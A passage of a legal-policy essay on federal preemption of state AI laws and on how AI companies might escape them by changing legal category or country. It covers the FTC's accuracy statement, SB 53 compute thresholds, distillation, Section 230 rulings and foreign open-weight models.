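The FTC is in a better position than the FCC in one important respect, because nobody disputes the FTC's jurisdiction over deception by AI companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in nearly every business. So the broadband cases, which were decided on an agency's lack of authority, do not defeat the FTC's theory.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC proposes to act against companies that distort their systems' outputs toward undisclosed objectives instead of the ones users reasonably expect. The argument that a state cannot force such distortion is sound, since section 5 would presumably prevail if a state ordered companies to lie to their customers. But it is hard to find a state that has done so.

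Accounts differ on which Colorado law the FTC had in mind. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes the rules at the center of the FTC's statement as already repealed. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the target is the revised act. The FTC (2026) wrote only that "Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act" appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. The difference matters legally because only the repealed act might have led a company to change its model's output. The revised act's duty to give notice does not make any model's output less accurate, and if undisclosed objectives are the problem, it is odd to preempt a law that requires more disclosure.

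The statement's form is another weakness. Thomas's doubt about whether a federal policy is "Law" would apply fully to a document that only describes how an agency reads its statute. A formal FTC rule would carry more weight, but the agency would have to complete a much slower procedure and then defend the rule in court. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary, notes that the scope of the implied preemption remains unresolved, as does when a disclosure would change what consumers expect.

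The FTC also has no exclusive jurisdiction like the CFTC's. Nearly every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and the states have enforced these laws alongside the FTC for decades. A court that found an actual contradiction between state and federal law would strike down only the contradictory state duty.

### If Congress separates development from use

The swap cases would become a much closer guide on AI preemption if Congress passed a statute. For example, if it preempted state laws on the "development" of AI models but not laws on their "use", roughly as the June 2026 House draft proposed, judges would have a federal text to interpret and would disagree about what it covers.

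Three state laws fall at different points along that line:

| State law | Main duty | Probable side of the line | Where a dispute would start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Development | Incidents that happen after release; protection for employees |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Companies notify people affected by AI decisions | Use | Any duty that reaches the company that built the tool |
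| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots disclose that they are software and respond to suicidal users | Use | Duties that a company can meet only by retraining the model |

SB 53 is the easiest of the three to classify as regulating development, since its safety plans describe how a company tests and secures a model. But if a customer uses a released model in a cyberattack and California requires the developer to report it within 15 days, the state could argue that the reporting requirement survives because the harm arose from use. The protection for employees who report dangers looks like ordinary employment law and would probably survive even if a judge decided that the rest of SB 53 regulated development.

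Colorado's act is also a fairly easy case. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans must tell the applicant, but the model doesn't have to change. The case would be harder if a state also required the software company that sold the model to document its training data for the bank. The bank needs that information to use the model responsibly, but the software company can provide it only by keeping records during development.

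SB 243 is the hardest case. The app can use a simple timer to remind a minor to take a break every three hours and a word filter to show a crisis hotline, and both are product features. But suppose a teenager describes suicidal thoughts in words the filter misses, and the model responds with encouragement. A court might find that the company's procedure was inadequate and that only retraining the model would fix it. The company would then argue that California was regulating model development, and California would argue that it was regulating a product sold to children.

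This is the same problem as in Newark and Las Vegas. Nobody would dispute what the company did or what the state demanded. The result would depend on whether a judge described the state's law by its subject, chatbots for children, or by its effect on a model that the company trains once for everybody. Nelson and Lee looked at what Nevada's law was aimed at, and under that approach SB 243 survives. Porter looked at whether the state was interfering with the activity Congress had reserved, and a judge who followed him might strike down the part of the law that required retraining.

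The word "development" would be about as troublesome as "event." Companies keep training their models after release. A firm that trains a free model further on its own hiring records has, at least in the ordinary sense, developed something in order to use it. If a court treated that extra training as development, a large share of businesses that use AI could claim to be developers and ask for protection from state hiring laws. Broadband Breakfast raises a similar worry about the FRONTIER Act, asking whether exceptions for privacy and civil rights law would hold up if courts read "developer" broadly.

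That bill defines its scope by a type of company and a list of subjects, whereas the June draft defined it by an activity. Either method has problems when one company both develops and deploys a model. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT and runs the service, so a rule about its chatbot applies to both a developer and a deployment. The CFTC faced the reverse problem with its October exclusion for sportsbooks, which it defined partly by who regulates the seller.

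States could also replace their rules on AI development with rules on AI use. For example, California might repeal its requirement that developers publish safety plans and instead forbid hospitals to use a model whose developer has not published one. The new law would regulate only use, but developers that wanted hospitals as customers would still have to publish plans. The Supreme Court considered a similar approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law prevented California from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses, so the state banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The justices unanimously struck down the ban as applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because otherwise a state could impose any rule on them by framing it as a rule about sales. A court would probably treat the hospital law the same way if it covered private hospitals.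 If it covered only the state's own hospitals, California could call it procurement.

Congress could reduce the uncertainty by defining "development" in detail or by letting an agency define it. Letting an agency define it would risk repeating what happened in 2026, when the CFTC proposed to include sports contracts in the definition of a swap while it was suing states over the same contracts. An agency that favored preemption could extend "development" to cover fine-tuning and safety filters, then reverse that under later leadership. Broadband's legal classification changed back and forth for more than 20 years before a court settled it.

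### Objections to the comparison

Critics can fairly say that the comparison focuses too much on who wins in the end, because a company can gain a great deal from a weak preemption claim if the case takes long enough. Kalshi has had an injunction against New Jersey since April 2025, and it built most of its sports business while courts were still considering whether the business was legal. Broadband is an even better example because the states won. The Justice Department sued California over SB 822 on the day the governor signed it in 2018, and the state agreed not to enforce the law while *Mozilla* was pending. SB 822 was due to take effect in January 2019, but enforcement didn't begin until March 2021. A federal judge blocked New York's $15 internet law in June 2021. The Second Circuit later reversed the injunction, but the law didn't take effect until January 2025, so low-income households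 went without the cheaper service for about three and a half years.

Appeals do not always shorten the wait. Judge Clifford Wallace, concurring in *ACA Connects*, complained that parties waste time by appealing preliminary orders in the mistaken hope of learning what appeals judges think of the whole case.

This objection is correct, and it limits what a state can conclude from the absence of an AI statute, but it applies less strongly to laws already in force. SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and no court has blocked it. A judge asked to do so would want evidence of serious harm before the case is decided, and publishing a safety plan costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue. New Jersey threatened to shut down part of Kalshi's business, which is a much easier injury to prove. Delay would help companies most against laws that ban a product or set its price, and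 few state AI laws do either.

A second objection is that preemption may not be the main legal threat to state AI laws. Gambling laws forbid conduct, but many AI laws require companies to publish something, which raises First Amendment questions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the free speech rights of social media companies by requiring them to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could bring a similar claim against SB 53 without citing any federal AI policy. California would answer that a safety plan contains facts about a company's own testing, not its opinions on controversial subjects. That difference seems real, but the event-contract cases don't help in judging it.

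The dormant commerce clause is another way to challenge state AI laws without a federal statute. Techdirt observes that a ruling against them on this ground could endanger most state regulation of the internet, including the age-verification and social media laws that Republican legislatures have passed.

The best challenge to the claim that preemption needs a statute comes from foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The law interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany, Austria and France to settle Holocaust-era claims, and five justices thought that was enough, even though Congress had not overridden the law. SB 53 is also a California disclosure law, and the administration often describes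 AI as a contest with China. If the president signed an agreement with another government on how countries should share information about dangerous models, a court might find that California's public reports interfered with it.

As of December 2026, the comparison is still strained. The agreements in *Garamendi* were formal commitments to other countries on settling wartime claims, a subject presidents have long handled, while a general wish to stay ahead of China is only a policy. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that a president's memorandum could not make Texas follow an international court's judgment against the United States, even though the country had a treaty obligation to comply. An executive order on AI has less legal support than that memorandum did.

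The last objection is that nobody can be certain how the present Supreme Court justices will treat the precedents, a point Feld makes despite being confident that those precedents favor the states. If the Court takes New Jersey's case, it could decide how much weight the presumption against preemption deserves, or whether an agency's decision to leave a product alone can displace state law. Either ruling would apply to AI. A ruling on whether a sports contract is a swap would matter much less outside the derivatives markets, however large its effect on Kalshi.

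## How AI companies can change category or country

Preemption would lift a state AI law from every company at once. A single company can sometimes escape such a law on its own by changing its product's legal category or the country it comes from, as Kalshi and Polymarket did with bets. Some of these moves have already happened in AI, and others are only possible:

| Move | Who decides | What the company avoids | Status in early December 2026 |
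|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device to wellness product | The company, through its claims, then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Review before sale, quality rules, injury reports | Documented |
| Product to speech | Judges | Liability for defective design | Argued in court, unsettled |
| Publisher to protected platform | Judges | Most state-law liability for the content | Meta won on promoting ads and lost an early round on writing them |
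| Developer to deployer | Each statute's definitions, then judges | Safety plans and incident reports | Possible |
| Above a threshold to below it | The company, when it plans its training | Safety plans and incident reports | Documented for chips, not for models |

### Medical device or wellness product

In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if the software encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A chatbot that offers breathing exercises for stress is therefore a wellness product. If the company sells the chatbot as a treatment for depression, it is a device, even if the underlying model is the same. The company then generally needs the FDA's permission to sell it, and must follow quality rules and report injuries.

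In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band whose software estimates the wearer's blood pressure. WHOOP called the feature a wellness tool, but the FDA said that a blood pressure reading is inherently tied to diagnosing hypertension. In January 2026 the agency loosened its guidance so that some wearables of this kind can count as wellness products. As with sports contracts, the company kept its classification until the regulator changed its position.

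The wellness category has a good purpose, since few people would want the FDA to review a step counter. A wellness app must still advertise truthfully and, if it acts as a companion, follow California's chatbot law.

### Product or speech

A company that sells a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful, while the First Amendment blocks many lawsuits over speech. Because a chatbot produces words, its maker would usually prefer that courts treat its output as speech rather than as a product.

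The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager, began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, shortly after he turned 14. He became attached to one of the characters and killed himself in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot writes.

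Conway refused on May 21, 2025, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage." She let the product claims proceed as far as they concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." The alleged defects included missing age checks and tools for reporting problems. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects."

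In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman calls her distinction illusory because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it says. He also argues, correctly, that words strung together are speech by definition, and a court that directly addressed the question would probably agree. But his objection to the distinction goes too far, because a missing age check is a defect that one can describe without quoting any conversation. The distinction does fail when the complaint is that the model encouraged a suicidal user, since the design and the words are then the same thing.

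No appeals court reviewed the order. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finish the settlement or reopen it. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies settled several similar suits at the same time. Companies still use the speech defense. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a suit against OpenAI by a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

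### Publisher or protected platform

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post and expressly overrides inconsistent state law. It is the closest thing AI companies have to the federal protection that Kalshi claims, and it requires no license. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* sets out three conditions: the defendant must run an online service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else must have provided that information.

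The last condition is the obstacle for a chatbot, because the company's own system writes the answer. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, told Reason that it would not protect the company behind a chatbot. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 as a defense, as a commentator told Fortune (2025). A service that shows users other people's text word for word has a much stronger claim to the law's protection.

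Two rulings by Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco on March 24, 2026, suggest where Section 230 protection ends. In both cases, people had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithms had spread the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred their claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, they alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text and generated images from the scammers' instructions, and he held that Section 230 does not protect that degree of participation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call the *Bouck* ruling unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit.

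The plaintiffs in *Bouck* lost anyway. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that in June Seeborg dismissed their case under a 1998 statute that bars many state-law suits over securities fraud. The claim that Meta helped write the ads had kept Section 230 from blocking the suit, but it also made the suit about Meta's own false statements to investors, which the 1998 statute covers.

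Companies face the same dilemma. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own speech strengthens its First Amendment defense but gives up Section 230 protection and invites defamation suits. The defendants in *Garcia* relied on listeners' rights, so they did not have to name a speaker. Google may not be able to avoid the issue in Delaware, where the activist Robby Starbuck is suing it over false accusations by its Bard chatbot. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams let the suit proceed under ordinary defamation precedents, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.

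### Developer or deployer

The main state safety laws bind whoever trains a model, so a company might put the training in one firm and the chatbot in another to keep the chatbot firm outside those laws. No AI company is known to have split itself for this reason, and most companies that call themselves deployers do so legitimately. A hospital that rents a model, for example, cannot write a safety plan for training that it never saw.

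*Garcia* suggests that a split would not protect the developer from lawsuits. The founders of Character Technologies built its underlying model at Google, which decided in 2021 not to release it. They left to start the company, and Google later licensed the technology and hired them back. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google was the manufacturer of a component part. Goldman fears that this could make any firm that licenses a model strictly liable for harm done by somebody else's app, and that developers would then keep their models to themselves. That would be a real drawback, but Conway relied on Google's alleged help in building the model into the app, which an ordinary licensor would not provide.

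### Just under 10²⁶

Legislators chose SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations because a company can estimate the total before training begins and because models trained with more computation have usually been more capable. The threshold doesn't measure what a model can do.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second and would reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. A 130-day run would use about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer would have no obligations under SB 53, although its model would be nearly as good as one trained for 15 more days. The developer would have to plan the shorter run from the start, because the law also covers anyone who begins training intending to pass the threshold.

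If the developer then trains the model further, using another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 adds these to the original run. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law applies. But if the developer publishes the model and another company does the further training, neither company has performed 10²⁶ operations itself, so probably neither is covered, even though the finished model is the same.

Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), saves far more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token, or word fragment, of text. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text therefore takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Then training it on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's answers adds only 6 × 10²¹. At $10 per million tokens,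 those answers cost $100,000. The student's training uses about 6% of the threshold in total. The student may come close to the teacher on the kinds of problem the answers cover, though it will usually be weaker elsewhere.

New York legislators anticipated this. The version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025, and later rewrote, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, computing for the student model in the example would cost about $8 million, so that clause would probably have covered it.

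Distillation is common and usually innocent, since companies distill their own large models to make cheaper ones. It is contested when a company uses a competitor's model without permission. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House Select Committee on China, writes that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest the outputs of American models. The developers apparently wanted to catch up with American companies, not to stay under a California threshold.

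Revenue thresholds have a different gap. They protect start-ups, but they can also exempt companies that have raised a lot of money and sell nothing. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. If it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would avoid SB 53's heavier duties, which depend on revenue. The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold would exempt it too.

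No AI developer is publicly known to have held back a training run to avoid a state law. The best evidence that companies design around numerical limits comes from chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered the A800, a version of its A100 with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, which put it under the limit. It did much the same with its next chip, the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and measured total processing power instead.

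### Foreign models on American servers

Polymarket moved abroad and kept its American customers. American companies also use models from Chinese AI developers, which were abroad from the start. The House Homeland Security Committee report, published on November 20, 2026, examines three of these companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three use Chinese models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up a model and run it without the developer's involvement.

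Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

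These companies were not looking for lighter rules. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) reproduces a July letter in which the chairmen listed competitive capability, lower cost and greater customization as reasons for choosing the models. Some government departments ban Chinese models, but companies may use them, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. In the parts of the House report that Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed, the committees did not accuse the three companies of breaking any law.

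The result still resembles arbitrage in one way, because Airbnb did not train a frontier model from scratch and so does not need a safety plan under SB 53. The law does not exempt foreign companies, so Alibaba would need one if it passed the threshold, but California would have to bring a company in Hangzhou before its courts to enforce this. Alibaba has something to lose because its shares trade in New York, but a smaller Chinese developer with no American office, customers or bank account could ignore the state.

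The committee chairmen compare the models to the Chinese telecommunications equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove. They think AI will be harder to remove, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. They also cite a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under American export restrictions, that an American developer rated as comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a model like that for a few thousand dollars.

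The chairmen's case is strongest on such capabilities and weaker on customer service. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The remaining concerns are dependence on the supplier and possible hidden flaws, which are better reasons to test the models than to treat Airbnb's assistant as a threat.

The supply of Chinese open-weight models may also shrink. New licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. If Beijing closed off new models, American companies could keep running the ones they have.

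### Blocking a website and recalling a file

Customers of an offshore betting site must keep returning to it to trade, deposit money and collect winnings. Each step gives a government a chance to block a connection, stop a payment or arrest someone. The product also disappears with the company, as Intrade's did when it shut down.

Once users have downloaded a model, they need nothing more from its developer. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file, which takes about 19 minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second line. Payment controls drove PartyGaming out of the American market, but they would not work here, because Airbnb and DoorDash made no payments that could be blocked. Even if a state persuaded the developer to withdraw the file, existing copies would keep working.

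States have much more power over AI that runs on a company's own servers. Minnesota banned tools that let users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image, effective August 1, 2026. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI disabled the capability for users in the state and moderated over 10% more of their image-editing requests. Like a sportsbook, xAI could tell roughly where its customers were and give one state a different product.

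xAI also sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), he thought that a company that feared serious harm would not have waited until days before the law took effect. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit paused enforcement during xAI's appeal, in an order that, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes, was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The pause frees xAI for now, but it reveals nothing about preemption.

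Companies can also try to choose the court. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes xAI's attempt to move a California case over sexualized images to Texas. The transfer would change the judges but might not change the law they apply, because when a case is transferred for convenience, the new federal court usually keeps using the first state's law.

A state cannot rely on regulating remote access when a person downloads an image model and runs it at home in Duluth. Minnesota's law covers software developers, but the developer may be anonymous or abroad. The state can still punish a person who distributes images made with the model, as it could before AI.

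### Remedies from other fields

The deployer is the easiest party to regulate because it usually has an office, customers and money in the state. Colorado's act already regulates deployers, and a state could require a company to test any model it uses for hiring, wherever the model came from. But the deployer has to know which models it is using. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the House report therefore recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. It also recommends banning Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such duties would apply to a company like Airbnb but would not deter a criminal using a copied model file.

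Regulators can also look at what a product does instead of what its seller calls it. In 1946 the Supreme Court held that selling strips of a Florida orange grove was selling securities, because buyers were investing in the grower's business. A comparable test for AI would cover any model that can help build a weapon, however many operations its training took. The June draft of the Great American AI Act partly took this approach. It would have required large developers to publish how they judged whether a model posed a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property, as Roll Call reported. But developers would have set their own thresholds, and the draft still used revenue to decide which developers had to comply. A capability test is harder to evade than a count of training operations, but a company cannot know the result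 until it has trained the model. The count therefore works better as an early filter than as the only test.

Anti-evasion clauses work best against deliberate splitting. Federal law requires banks to report cash deposits above $10,000 and makes it a crime to divide a deposit to avoid the report. SB 53 has two modest clauses of this kind, which add up a developer's later training and count the revenue of its affiliates. The European Union goes further. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. In the earlier example, the second company's 2 × 10²⁵ operations are only 22% of the original 9 × 10²⁵, so it would avoid the EU duties too. A lower threshold would cover that company, but also many small firms making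 harmless adjustments. A clause that depends on intent would spare those firms, but prosecutors would have to show why a company chose 130 days over 145.

A legal way back into the market did more about offshore betting than any ban. The House report applies the same logic to customers of Chinese AI models by proposing an American open-weight program. Those customers might switch if a domestic model matched the Chinese ones on price and quality. Foreign developers need a different route. The EU requires most of those that sell general-purpose models there to appoint a representative in Europe whom regulators can contact, though it exempts many open models. An American state could recognize foreign developers' safety plans if they appointed a local representative. Polymarket accepted supervision because it wanted American customers' money, but a developer that gives its model away has less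 reason to accept it.
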